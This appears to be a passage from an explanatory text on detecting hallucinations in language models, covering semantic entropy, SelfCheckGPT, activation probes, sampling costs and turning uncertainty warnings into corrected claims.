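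This score detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true. It also beat a version of P(True), although P(True) was slightly more accurate once both methods had rejected the most doubtful 20% of claims. Most of the method's errors came from questions that did not address the claim's main point.

The new answers were not fully independent of the draft, because the prompt included the biography up to that claim. The earlier text helps the model understand the question, but an error in it may influence all the answers in the same way. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) found that, on most of its tasks, whether a part of a long output was correct depended on how many of the earlier parts were correct. This held for reasoning models as well.

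*Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) sorts 25 samples by whether they support a claim, contradict it or do neither, and calculates the entropy across these three groups. The entropy is zero whether all 25 support the claim or all 25 contradict it. SelfCheckGPT's average doesn't have this problem, because a claim that no sample supports gets the highest possible score.

Grouping can wrongly separate answers that agree. When Farquhar and colleagues asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, some answers gave "1 October 1998" and others only "1998". The program put these in separate groups and wrongly flagged the answer as a confabulation. Ten correct answers split evenly in this way have an entropy of 0.69 nats, not far below the 0.90 in the worked example. Grouping can also merge answers that differ in one important detail, which hides real disagreement.

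*Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) compared automatic groupings of answers with a person's. The methods based on mutual implication agreed with the person on about 80% to 90% of answer pairs. Farquhar and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to group the short answers. This is help from a second model, but GPT-3.5 judged only whether two answers meant the same thing, not whether they were true.

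### The cost of sampling and estimates from activations

Generating ten samples takes about ten times as much computation as generating one answer, and the comparisons add to this. If all ten answers differ, the program must compare 45 pairs in both directions. Checking a biography with seven claims by the method above takes about 140 model calls, not counting any used for grouping. For an average passage of eight sentences, SelfCheckGPT generates 20 extra passages and runs 160 checks.

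Taking fewer samples uses less compute but misses rarer answers. With ten samples, an answer with a 5% probability will not appear 60% of the time. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) uses Bayesian statistics to estimate the entropy from only a few samples.

Checking the probability of a single answer takes less compute than repeated sampling, but it can hide the model's uncertainty. Bahuguna examined samples in which Qwen2.5-7B reasoned to an answer other than its most common one. When writing that answer, the model typically gave its chosen letter a probability at least 700 million times that of the next option. The reasoning had probably settled the answer by then, so the uncertainty was visible only across samples.

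*Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) introduces probes, simple classifiers that use the model's activations from a single answer to predict whether semantic entropy would be high. Training a probe requires many sampled answers but no answer key, and afterwards the model has to answer each question only once. Because the probe is trained to predict semantic entropy, its training doesn't teach it to detect errors that semantic entropy misses.

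A probe trained on right and wrong answers could also detect repeated errors, but it needs labels and may not work on new subjects. In Tan and colleagues' experiments, the AUROC on self-consistent errors was 0.75 to 0.86 when the training and test questions came from the same set, and 0.69 to 0.79 when they came from different sets. Both kinds of probe need the model's activations, which companies with closed models rarely provide to users.

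Adding a second model's activations improved detection, but those activations are external feedback. They help because models often make different errors. When Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same one only 9.6% of the time. However, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors are correlated, especially among accurate models and those from the same developer, which may make this approach less effective.

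### From a warning to a correction

Semantic entropy and SelfCheckGPT warn that a claim may be wrong but do not correct it. A system can respond to the warning by declining to answer, marking the claim as doubtful or looking it up. To replace the claim, it needs another answer. Choosing the most common one among the samples is a form of voting and has the same limits on reliability.

Claim-by-claim checking can supply that answer, and repeated sampling can show whether it is stable. A program could put each checking question to the model ten times, without the draft in view, and compare the answers with one another and with the draft:

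| New answers | Likely explanation | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Agree with one another and the draft | The model has learned the fact, or repeats an error | Keep the claim |
| Agree with one another but not the draft | The draft contains a slip | Replace the claim |
| Disagree with one another | The model is guessing | Remove the claim, mark it or look it up |

In the earlier example of politicians born in New York City, one wrong answer removed Bernie Sanders from the list. If the model answered Brooklyn in six of ten samples and Burlington in four, the program would mark his name as doubtful instead of deleting it. Nelson Rockefeller, who was born in Maine, would stay on the list if the model answered New York City every time.
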